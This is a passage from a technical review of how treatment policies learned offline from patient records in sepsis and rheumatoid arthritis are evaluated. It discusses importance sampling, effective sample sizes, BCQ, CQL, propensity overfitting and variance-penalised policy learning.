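| Maximum dose of both drugs for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, choosing treatments at random scored better than the doctors and all four learned policies. The doubly robust estimates are stranger, because they rank every policy far above the doctors and put giving everyone the maximum dose of both drugs in second place. If these stays also averaged about 13 intervals, the doctors' patients lost roughly a third of a point per interval. The deep Q-network's estimated loss for a whole stay is less than half of what the doctors' patients lost in one interval.

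Luo and colleagues use these policies to test the evaluation methods: if a policy that ignores the patient scores higher than experienced doctors, the score should not be trusted. Both methods fail this test on these data, so the scores are not evidence that doctors should treat at random. The failure also undermines the comparison among the learned policies, which relied on the same methods.

Of the four learning methods, only the deep Q-network has no mechanism for staying near recorded actions. It had the best score of the four in both columns, but by far the lowest agreement with the doctors, at 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The other three scored between 0.23 and 0.34. This pattern would be expected if distance from practice made the estimates noisier and the noise happened to be favourable. Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimated behaviour policy.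 The largest weights come from decisions with a very small estimated probability, where the estimate's errors also tended to be largest. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that better-calibrated probabilities would help. When Luo and colleagues recalibrated theirs, the largest weights grew larger, and some of the naive policies still scored better than the doctors.

The failures depend on the reward, since the learned policies generally did better than the naive ones when only survival counted. Luo and colleagues also see promise in particular groups of patients, such as those whose condition improved quickly but with large swings. In that group, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 and the doctors −3.41, but the uniform random policy also beat the doctors, with −3.14, so it is hard to give the result much weight.

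### Choices made before any learning

A policy's distance from practice also depends on decisions about the data that have little to do with medicine. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor who followed one of these policies would depart from the others most of the time, and the records provide no basis for choosing among them.

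The available actions also affect what a policy recommends. When the same group let an algorithm decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. This happened because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once it could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

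The four-hour interval causes a subtler problem. In the AI Clinician's data, a patient's heart rate is averaged over the same four hours as the fluid dose is totalled, so the "state" partly describes what happened after the treatment began. A patient whose blood pressure recovered because of a vasopressor can look like one who received the drug when their pressure was already fine. When Luo and colleagues prepared their version of the data, they found the current interval's fluid dose among the patient's measurements and removed it because it was part of the action. Some laboratory results are also timestamped when the blood was drawn, before any doctor could have seen them.

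Testing on held-out patients cannot reveal such faults, because their records have the same intervals and the same misplaced information. A simulation can help, because researchers can run the policy in it and observe the consequences. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simulated trial.

Researchers are still publishing sepsis policies, including one built on a language model in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), and still using weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies it to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the older database, and obtains confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap draws patients repeatedly from the same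 records to see how much the estimate varies. This works well when many patients have substantial weight in the estimate and badly when few do. If 25 patients match a policy and all of them lived, every bootstrap sample that includes any of them will give an estimate of 100% survival, and the interval will have zero width. Yet 25 survivors out of 25 are compatible with a true mortality of up to about 11%. More resampling does not fix this, so readers need to know how the weights were distributed before they can interpret the interval.

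Prospective evidence would avoid most of these difficulties, but it remains rare across medicine. The 2026 paper on temporal resampling reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records. Forty-five evaluated the policies only on historical data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial with patients.

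## Rheumatoid arthritis: recommending only the most common treatments

The advice to stay near practice doesn't specify how near or by what method. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from a model of what doctors do and let the new policy recommend only the treatments that doctors choose most often for a given kind of patient. Fredrik Johansson, a member of the team, also co-wrote the 2018 critique of sepsis policies, and the method follows that critique's advice almost literally. It mostly gives up the search for the best treatment so that the records contain enough patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations to estimate its value.

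Matsson and colleagues' main example is rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Doctors usually start with an older, conventional drug. If that fails, they can try a biologic drug, most often one that blocks an inflammatory protein called TNF, or a drug from a newer class called JAK inhibitors. The study uses eight treatment options: a conventional drug alone, none of these drugs, and three classes of newer drug, each with or without a conventional one. At visits about six months apart, the doctor scores disease activity from 0 to 76, with 10 as the upper limit of low activity, and decides whether to change the treatment. The reward for each decision is 10 minus the score at the next visit.

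Policies are much easier to evaluate for rheumatoid arthritis than for sepsis, because the typical patient has four recorded decisions, and in most of them the doctor continues the same drug.

### From a model of practice to a policy

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether disease activity is above some threshold, until each patient lands in a group called a leaf. The treatments that doctors gave within a leaf supply the estimated behaviour policy $\hat\mu(a\mid s)$. The new policy keeps the $k$ most common of them and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one:

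$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\hat\mu(a\mid s)/Z_k(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ commonest in } s,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Z_k(s)$ is the share of decisions that the $k$ commonest treatments account for. Suppose the doctors of one leaf chose drug A 60% of the time, B 20%, C 10% and other drugs for the rest. With $k=1$ the policy always gives A. With $k=2$ it gives A to three quarters of these patients and B to a quarter. When $k$ equals the number of options, the policy is current practice again.

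The weight on each decision is $\pi_k/\hat\mu$, which equals $1/Z_k(s)$ for the $k$ most common decisions and zero for all others. In the example, the nonzero weight is 1.67 for $k=1$ and 1.25 for $k=2$. If $Z_k$ were the same in every leaf, a log of $n$ patients with $H$ decisions each would have an effective sample size of about $nZ_k^H$. Raising $k$ therefore increases overlap, because more patients have nonzero weight in the estimate.

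The weight at a single decision is also bounded. The $k$ most common of $K$ treatments account for at least $k/K$ of the decisions, so no weight exceeds $K/k$, which is 8 for the strictest arthritis policy. The small probabilities of rare treatments never appear in a denominator, which matters because Luo and colleagues found that errors in those probabilities caused much of the problem in sepsis.

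Matsson and colleagues recommend always evaluating the $k=1$ policy, and raising $k$ if the data are too sparse to evaluate it with confidence. They also propose a variant that uses outcomes. Let $\hat O(s,a)$ be the average outcome among patients in the same leaf who received treatment $a$. The variant recommends

$$\underset{a\,\in\,\text{Top-}k(s)}{\arg\max}\ \hat O(s,a),$$

the treatment with the best record among the $k$ commonest. This looks like a small change, but it gives up most of the control over overlap, because the winner can be the least common of the $k$.

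### Carrying on and switching

An ordinary tree fitted to the arthritis records spends many of its branches on the question of which drug the patient is already taking, and then repeats much the same rules under each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore use separate trees. One estimates the probability $\hat c(s)$ that the patient switches at this visit. Another, trained only on switches, estimates the probability $\hat m(a\mid s)$ of each new treatment. With $a^-$ for the previous treatment, the two combine as

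$$\hat\mu(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-\hat c(s) & \text{if } a=a^-,\\[4pt] \hat c(s)\,\dfrac{\hat m(a\mid s)}{1-\hat m(a^-\mid s)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A third tree handles the first prescription, which is usually a TNF inhibitor. On a standard measure of predictive accuracy, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the three trees scored 94.9 in arthritis, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for a neural network with access to the full history. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, was 1.3 for the three trees and 2.7 for the single tree. The split brought no improvement in sepsis, which is unsurprising because doctors adjust those doses continuously.

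In one large group of arthritis patients, fewer than 7% switch drugs at any visit. Suppose the switching model gives a patient in that group a 6% chance of switching, and half of such switches are to a TNF inhibitor combined with a conventional drug. The $k=1$ policy recommends staying on the current drug, and a matching record gets a weight of 1.06. For the policy to recommend the combination instead, the estimated chance of switching, $\hat c$, would have to satisfy $\hat c/2 > 1-\hat c$, so more than two thirds of such patients would have to be switching already. The $k=1$ policy therefore mostly recommends staying on the current drug. The exceptions are patients whom most doctors already switch, such as some with high disease activity who are taking only a conventional drug.

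With $k=2$, the outcome-guided variant can choose the combination for this patient. Doctors chose it 3% of the time, so at a single visit, a matching record gets a weight of 33 and the other 97% get zero.

### Apparent gain and effective patients

The arthritis data came from CorEvitas, an American registry of roughly 42,000 patients. The study used the 1,565 who had started their first biologic or JAK inhibitor while in the registry and had two years of regular follow-up. The sepsis data covered 11,482 patients from the MIMIC database, with the usual 25 dose combinations and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Matsson and colleagues split each dataset at random 50 times, learned the policies on one part and evaluated them on the other by weighted importance sampling. The test part held about 779 arthritis patients or 2,297 sepsis patients. For comparison, they trained four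 reinforcement-learning policies, three with code from Luo and colleagues, and added a policy that picks treatments at random.

| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment ($k=1$) | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
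| Two commonest | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 566 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 278 |
| Three commonest | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Best outcome among two | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.7) | 19 | 80.7 (75.7 to 93.9) | 15.5 |
| Best outcome among three | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 0.0 (−4.2 to 3.7) | 3.0 | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
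| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

The ranges in brackets are interquartile ranges, so a quarter of the splits gave a result below the range and a quarter above it. They are much narrower than 95% confidence intervals would be. The paper describes the main entries as averages, but at least some must be medians. For the random sepsis policy, a quarter of the splits gave a result of 59.7 or less and no result can exceed 100, so the average cannot be above 90.

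The random policy has the highest sepsis value in the table, 97.9, which would mean a mortality of about 1%, against 14% under the doctors. The estimate is this high because the effective sample size is only 1.6. About 86% of these patients survived, so an estimate that depends on a single patient will usually be 100, whatever the policy. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a random policy as a lower bound on performance. That bound is sensible for the policy's true value but, on this evidence, unreliable for its estimated value.

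Among the policies that choose by outcome or by a learned value, the larger apparent gains in arthritis also come with small samples. Picking the best outcome among three treatments gives the highest estimated value in arthritis, 3.2, with an effective sample size of 17 patients. The learned policies have effective sample sizes between 3 and 7. These results don't show that the policies are bad. Batch-constrained Q-learning has an estimated value below current practice, but with an effective sample size of 7, this is weak evidence of harm, just as the random policy's estimated value of 1.7 is weak evidence of benefit.

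Policies limited to the most common treatments have smaller gains, but their estimates rest on far more patients. Setting $k=1$ corresponds to an average disease score of 9.3, compared with 11.1 under current practice, which moves the average from just above the limit for low disease activity to just below it. The range for $k=1$ is well separated from the range for current practice. As $k$ rises from 1 to 3, the effective sample size grows from 406 to 639, and two thirds of the gain disappears.

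In sepsis, the same change in $k$ multiplies the effective sample by ten and barely changes the value. For one test set, the standard error is about 8 points with 64 effective patients at $k=1$ and under 3 points with 629 at $k=3$. The gain of 2.5 points for $k=1$ could therefore easily be due to chance. The gain of 3.5 points for $k=3$ deserves more attention, because it is a little larger than its standard error and all 50 splits together use more patients than any one test set. A gain of that size would mean a fall in mortality of just under two percentage points.

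The formula $nZ_k^H$ helps explain why the two diseases differ. In rheumatoid arthritis, with four decisions per patient, an effective sample of 406 out of 779 implies that doctors choose the most common treatment about 85% of the time. In sepsis, with six decisions per patient, an effective sample of 64 out of 2,297 implies that they choose the most common dose about 55% of the time. The figure for the three most common doses together is about 81%.

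These sepsis figures also depend on how many hours of treatment are evaluated. Matsson and colleagues used the first 24, whereas the AI Clinician study used up to 72. At the same rates of agreement, evaluating 18 decisions instead of six would leave about 47 effective patients for $k=3$ and none for $k=1$. The shorter window makes evaluation possible, but it only estimates what would happen if the policy chose the doses on the first day and doctors treated the patient as usual afterwards.

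### Why constrained learning did not produce an evaluable policy

Two of the learned policies came from methods designed to stay near the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, describe the problem that led to the first, *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ). They trained two learners on the same stream of data from a simulated robot. Only one learner controlled the robot, and the other performed much worse in every trial. When a learner that controls the robot overestimates an action, it tries the action and the resulting data correct the error. A learner that works from fixed records cannot correct its overestimates this way, and because it looks for the highest value, it tends to choose the actions it overestimates.

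BCQ removes unusual actions from consideration. The original version generates candidate actions that resemble those in the records. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a simpler version for a fixed list of actions:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\ Q(s,a)\quad\text{over actions with}\quad \frac{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}{\max_b\hat\mu(b\mid s)}>\tau .$$

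The algorithm applies the same restriction to the next action when it computes its training targets, so a value extrapolated for a very rare action cannot spread to earlier decisions. A threshold $\tau$ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

This is close to the outcome-guided variant of Matsson and colleagues. Both methods choose the highest-scoring action from a shortlist of fairly common ones, and both ended up with effective sample sizes between 7 and 20 patients. In the earlier example of a leaf, doctors chose A 60% of the time and B 20%. With $\tau=0.3$, B is on the shortlist because 20% is more than 0.3 times 60%. One patient in five received B, which may be plenty for estimating B's effect at that step. But if the policy chooses an action this common at each of six decisions, only $0.2^6$ of the patients match it throughout, or about 0.15 of a patient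 in a test set of 2,297. Whole-sequence weights need the same patient to match at every decision, whereas the value function can combine one patient's first decision with another's second.

BCQ is guaranteed to match or outperform the behaviour policy from any recorded starting point. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one example of each transition is enough, but patients in the same state may respond differently to the same treatment.

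*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimated value of those that doctors seldom took. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a\hat\mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

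where $y$ is the ordinary training target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the highest value in the state, so training pushes down whichever actions look best and pushes up those that doctors took. If each action's value can vary freely, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big),\qquad p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

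with $\bar y$ for the average target. The fraction in the penalty is an importance weight, for a policy that favours high values.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, sampling error aside, CQL underestimates a policy's value by an amount that grows with the policy's distance from practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this distance is the chi-squared divergence. It is the right distance to penalise because it also determines the effective sample size.

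The penalty still doesn't guarantee overlap, because a high enough estimated benefit outweighs it. If doctors choose an action 5% of the time and its estimated value is so far above the others that $p$ is close to 1, the deduction is about $19\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the setting in the 2026 sepsis study that includes a random policy, and rewards of ±100, that is 9.5 points, or about five percentage points of mortality. The learned policy will still favor a treatment this rare if its estimated benefit is clearly larger than that.

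The penalties also add over a sequence of decisions, while importance weights multiply. If the policy chooses an action that has a 20% probability in observed practice at each of six decisions, the penalties sum to at most $24\alpha$, but the mean squared weight is $5^6$, or 15,625.

Staying close to practice only in the overall mix of treatments is an even weaker property. In diabetes records, *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) found that the mix of treatments under CQL was much closer to standard care than under a less constrained method. But two policies can prescribe each drug equally often to different patients, in which case the similar mix does not improve the weights.

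CQL may nevertheless find good policies. On EpiCare, a simulated benchmark where researchers can run a policy and observe the results, *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the highest rewards for CQL among the methods it compared. A deep Q-network averaged 52.9 and a random policy −3.9. CQL and BCQ make a learner less likely to choose an action because its value was overestimated. They don't ensure that the result can be confirmed from old records, and spreading the policy's probability across more actions afterwards does little to help. In a similar arthritis experiment, Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, gave every action at least a 1% chance under a Q-learning policy, and the effective sample rose only from 3 patients to 5.

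### Doubts about the estimates

Matsson and colleagues list their use of only importance sampling as a limitation. They accept that doubly robust estimates might vary less, but argue that every method does worse when the evaluated policy is far from observed practice. This argument is convincing for the learned policies, because a doubly robust estimate with an effective sample size of 2 to 19 patients would depend almost entirely on its value model. In sepsis, Luo and colleagues found that the value model's largest errors clustered where it predicted high values, at least when the reward depended mainly on survival.

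The reply is less convincing for the policies that keep common treatments, because they overlap enough with observed practice for a second method to be a useful check. The arthritis estimates could also have used more of the data. Rewards arrive at every visit, so step-wise weights would have kept each patient's rewards from before the first mismatch.

Confounding is a bigger worry for arthritis, where chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Matsson and colleagues warn that the outcome-guided variant is especially vulnerable to it. If the patients in a leaf who received a particular drug were healthier in some unrecorded way, the variant will select that drug for its good results, and the estimate will count the same advantage again. Small groups cause a similar problem even without confounding, because the drug with the best average of the three is often the one whose patients did well by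 chance.

The same worry applies to $k=1$, though less obviously. Its 406 effective patients are largely people whose doctors saw no reason to change their treatment for two years. A doctor who switches a patient in a leaf where 94% stay on the same treatment probably has a reason, such as side effects or early signs that the drug is wearing off. If that reason also predicts worse disease at the next visit, leaving out the switchers raises the estimate even if switching helped them. This bias would shrink as $k$ rises and the estimate includes the switchers again, and the estimated gain does shrink as $k$ rises. A real advantage of common treatments would produce the same pattern, so the table isn't enough to distinguish the two.

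Matsson and colleagues reply that a readable tree at least lets doctors judge whether it includes the right variables. If it does, and is deep enough, the remaining variation within a leaf reflects differences between doctors, not patients. They acknowledge that unmeasured confounders may remain. This is a concern here because only 278 and 304 of the 1,565 patients had baseline results recorded for two antibody tests that help doctors predict the course of the disease. A small tree also adjusts only coarsely for confounding, since each leaf must hold at least 1% to 5% of the training data and the patients in it may differ in ways that matter.

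In a further experiment, Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of switching by up to 50 percentage points and found that estimated disease activity fell for most values of $k$. Yet in the group where few patients switch, the $k=1$ policy looks good even though it recommends no switches. The researchers advise caution because the variance rose sharply, as expected from the weights. Where 5% of patients switch, a policy under which 55% switch gives each switcher a weight of 11 per visit.

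### Following the majority

A policy that recommends only the most common treatments may also repeat common mistakes. The authors concede that it may not be the best policy in the data and that they cannot guarantee it will improve on practice. They argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value" and that the policy draws on the collective judgement of many doctors.

Recommending only the most common treatment ($k=1$) protects against some kinds of mistake better than others. If doctors mostly agree on a good treatment and depart from it haphazardly, $k=1$ removes the departures. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues tested something like this with Atari games. The player that produced their data made a random move 20% of the time in most games, and BCQ, working much like an imitator, matched or exceeded the same player without the random moves. But if most doctors make the same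 mistake, $k=1$ recommends it for all similar patients. It also discards whatever a minority of better doctors do differently.

New drugs are a particular problem because they are prescribed to only a minority of patients at first. Matsson's thesis reports a shift from TNF inhibitors towards JAK inhibitors as the first advanced treatment between 2012 and 2021. A model that pools those years without including the date as a variable will tend to recommend the older treatment. Counts of past prescriptions can't show whether that treatment is better.

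Standardising care also makes later research harder. Matsson's thesis notes that variation between doctors allows researchers to evaluate departures from standard care. It found wide variation, with most patients having followed a unique sequence of drugs after several changes of therapy. If every doctor adopted the $k=1$ policy, the next set of records would contain only one treatment for each kind of patient and would have no support for any other policy, including the practice it replaced. If doctors followed the policy 95% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other seven options, each alternative would be given to about 7 patients in a thousand.

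Experiments with learning algorithms mostly support this. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues found that standard methods did worse than the player that produced their data, whereas earlier researchers had done well with varied data from a player that was still learning. In the 2018 robot experiments, a standard learner failed completely on data from a single expert. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL did worse in two simulated tasks as random behaviour replaced expert behaviour in the data, so variety alone is not enough.

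Matsson and colleagues don't address this objection directly. They describe the variation that their policy would remove as unwarranted, and Matsson's thesis adds that reducing it may improve care and lower costs. Even if both claims are true, the variation can still be useful to researchers. A policy with $k=2$ or 3 would preserve some of it, but its value for research would depend on who picks among the permitted treatments. Matsson and colleagues leave the choice to the doctor, with the probabilities as a guide. The doctor's unrecorded reasons would then confound the next set of records, as they may have confounded this one. If the clinic instead drew the treatment at random with the stated probabilities, the new records would have known weights and no confounding of that choice, but the clinic would be running a trial and would need its patients' consent.

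## One-off decisions: penalising policies the log supports poorly

When each record holds a single decision, such as which advertisement a website showed or which drug a doctor prescribed, the importance weight is a single ratio, so it cannot grow over a sequence of decisions. That makes it fairly easy to evaluate one policy with good overlap. Learning a policy is harder because the computer compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which may be an overestimate.

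*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* gives a small example with two policies and 1,000 records. The log covers the better policy well and the worse one poorly. A learner that picks the policy with the higher estimate chooses the worse one 36.5% of the time. Real learners search through thousands of candidates or more, so some of the poorly covered ones will almost certainly look much better than they are.

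### Propensity overfitting

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients die whatever anyone does. Doctors chose between drugs A and B by tossing a coin. No two patients have the same measurements, so a flexible policy can treat each one separately. Now take the policy that gives every survivor the drug they received and every patient who died the other drug. Survivors have a weight of $1/0.5=2$ and the dead have a weight of 0. Importance sampling therefore puts the policy's mortality at

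$$\frac{1}{1000}\big(500\times2\times0+500\times0\times1\big)=0 .$$

Its true mortality is 50%, the same as that of every other policy.

The usual checks do not catch this. The weights average exactly 1, as they should. The effective sample size is 500, about the same as for a policy of giving everyone drug B. Weighted importance sampling also estimates 100% survival, and its estimated standard error is zero because every patient with a positive weight survived.

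Importance sampling is still unbiased for any policy fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, but here the outcomes determined the policy. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this problem *propensity overfitting*. The learner improves its score by changing the weights, rather than by fitting chance patterns in the outcomes as in ordinary overfitting. If the analyst codes good outcomes as large numbers and bad ones as zero, the learner gains by repeating the logged actions, because every match adds to the score. If the analyst counts deaths instead, the learner gains by avoiding those actions. In one of the paper's examples with $k$ possible actions, the best policy has an average loss of −2, but a policy that repeats the log has an estimated loss of −$k$ or lower, which with 100 actions is at least fifty times better than the best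 possible result.

Testing a policy on new records reveals whether it has memorised individual patients. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) points out that new records are less useful for detecting a policy that avoids being evaluated on a recognisable group. If the policy treats the sickest patients in a way that doctors almost never did, few of the sickest patients in the new records will have been treated that way either, as with the "never treat" policy in sepsis.

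### A penalty on variance

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed choosing the policy with the best guarantee instead of the best estimate. With outcomes scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), their method maximises

$$\hat V_M(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}},\qquad \hat V_M(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i\min(M,w_i),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the terms $r_i\min(M,w_i)$. The number $M$ caps the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper uses losses from −1 to 0, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The scaling is part of the method. It makes a record with zero weight count as if the patient had died, so a policy gains nothing by avoiding the log.

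The penalty comes from a theorem that holds for all policies in the class at once. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V_M(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{18\,Q\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}-\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},$$

where $Q$ grows with the logarithm of the number of effectively different policies. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes the attraction of this form. When the variance is small enough, the error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many records reduce it a hundredfold, not tenfold. The constants are too large for practical use, though. Even for a single policy, with 1,000 records, a cap of 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 80 percentage points. Analysts therefore drop it and tune $\lambda$.

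No value of $\lambda$ fixes the coin-toss example. Each record contributes $r_i$ to the estimate under current practice and $2r_i$ under the overfitted policy. This doubles both the estimate and its standard deviation, so the overfitted policy's penalised score is always twice that of current practice. The overfitted policy therefore scores higher as long as both scores are positive. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 32, both scores are negative, and both policies score below one that gives every patient the drug they did not receive. That policy matches no records, so its estimate has no variance and its score is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims warn about this second failure and suggest keeping $\lambda$ low enough for current practice to score above zero.

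The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem accounts for the size of the policy class. A class that allows a separate decision for each of 1,000 patients contains $2^{1000}$ policies, so $Q$ is at least 693 and the theorem's $\lambda$ is above 111. With $\lambda$ that large, no policy has a positive guarantee. A variance penalty therefore has to be combined with a limited class of policies, such as small trees or linear rules.

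Swaminathan and Joachims later combined the penalty with weighted importance sampling, so that the estimate no longer depends on how the analyst codes the outcomes. This consistently improved results on their classification benchmarks, and *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes the estimator as a standard tool. In the coin-toss example, however, weighted importance sampling makes the penalty useless because the estimated variance of the overfitted policy is zero.

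### Allowing only what similar patients received

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a condition that ordinary checks do not test. A policy can change which treatment a patient gets but not which patients arrive, so the weights should average 1 within each kind of patient as well as overall. In the coin-toss example, the weights average 2 among the survivors and 0 among the dead.

Enforcing the condition exactly isn't possible when every patient is unique, because the policy would have to copy the log. Liu and colleagues instead restrict each patient to *eligible actions*, which are the ones that somebody similar received:

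$$A(x)=\{a:\ \text{some record }(x_i,a)\text{ has }\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)\le d\}.$$

The POELA algorithm sets the probability of every other action to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities, and maximises the capped, weighted estimate with a variance penalty. With $d=0$, the coin-toss policy must repeat every recorded treatment, and weighted importance sampling returns the correct 50%.

They prove that the weights in the neighbourhood of any recorded patient sum to at least $1-dL|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how quickly the policy can change between similar patients. This holds because each eligible action appears at least once in the neighbourhood, and a record's weight is never less than the policy's probability of the recorded action. The bound, when positive, stops a group's total weight from falling to zero, but it is weak. The weights of 50 similar patients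 should sum to about 50, while the guaranteed minimum is never more than 1. With 25 actions, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $dL$ is below 0.04.

The rule also excludes some treatments that doctors could have chosen but happened not to choose for any similar patient. Those treatments become eligible as the log grows. Because a single precedent is enough, a very rare treatment can still get a very large weight, and if $d$ is too large, every treatment is eligible.

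An analyst could instead require a minimum probability under the estimated behaviour policy, much as BCQ does. Liu and colleagues argue that this is less reliable when there are many possible patient states, because a fitted model can assign a fairly high probability to a treatment that no similar patient received. They tested the alternatives on sequences of decisions, where a policy can avoid part of the log even more easily. One test simulated slow-growing brain tumours, with a monthly choice of whether to give chemotherapy. Its scores run from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by direct experiment. They ran this test with an incomplete patient state and again with a Markov one. The other test used sepsis records, scoring survival as 100 and death as 0.

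| Method | Tumour, incomplete state: true value | Overestimate | Tumour, Markov state: true value | Overestimate | Sepsis: estimated value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 | 92.3 | 437 |
| Minimum probability in practice | 77.0 | 16.1 | 69.2 | 24.9 | 90.2 | 298 |
| Variance penalty alone | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 30.8 | 86.9 | 289 |
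| BCQ | 13.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 207 |
| PQL, a pessimistic form of Q-learning | 19.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 | −2.7 | 27.0 | 218 |

The simulator results are better evidence because the true values are known. With an incomplete state, POELA beat the variance penalty by 19 points, but that is only about 1.3 standard errors over five runs. POELA's consistency is more convincing, as its average had a standard error of 1.7 points, against about 15 for the variance penalty. Its estimates on validation data were also close to the true values. When the state was Markov, PQL did better, as Liu and colleagues expected.

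The sepsis result is harder to believe because a value of 92.3 means a mortality of about 8%, compared with 19% under the doctors. The policy would therefore prevent more than half of all deaths. The AI Clinician's estimate was implausible for the same reason. When the researchers changed only the model of the doctors' behaviour, POELA's estimate fell to 86.4 with one model and 88.8 with another. Restricting the policy to eligible actions may well have reduced overfitting, but the estimate still depends heavily on $\mu$ and on the absence of confounding.

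### Subtracting each policy's own uncertainty

Older guarantees for policy learning usually assume *uniform overlap*, the strict version of support with a minimum probability for every action. One treatment that doctors almost never use can make such a guarantee worthless, even if nobody would want to recommend it. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, show that pessimism removes the need for this assumption. Their method chooses

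$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\big\{\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\big\},$$

where $\hat V$ is a doubly robust estimate and $R(\pi)$ is large enough that, with high probability, $|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le R(\pi)$ for every policy in the class. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy in the class. Then

$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The left inequality holds because $R(\hat\pi)$ bounds the error in the chosen policy's estimate. The middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound, and the right one because the estimate for $\pi^*$ is at most $R(\pi^*)$ below its true value. The final bound depends on the uncertainty of the best policy but not on that of the chosen policy.

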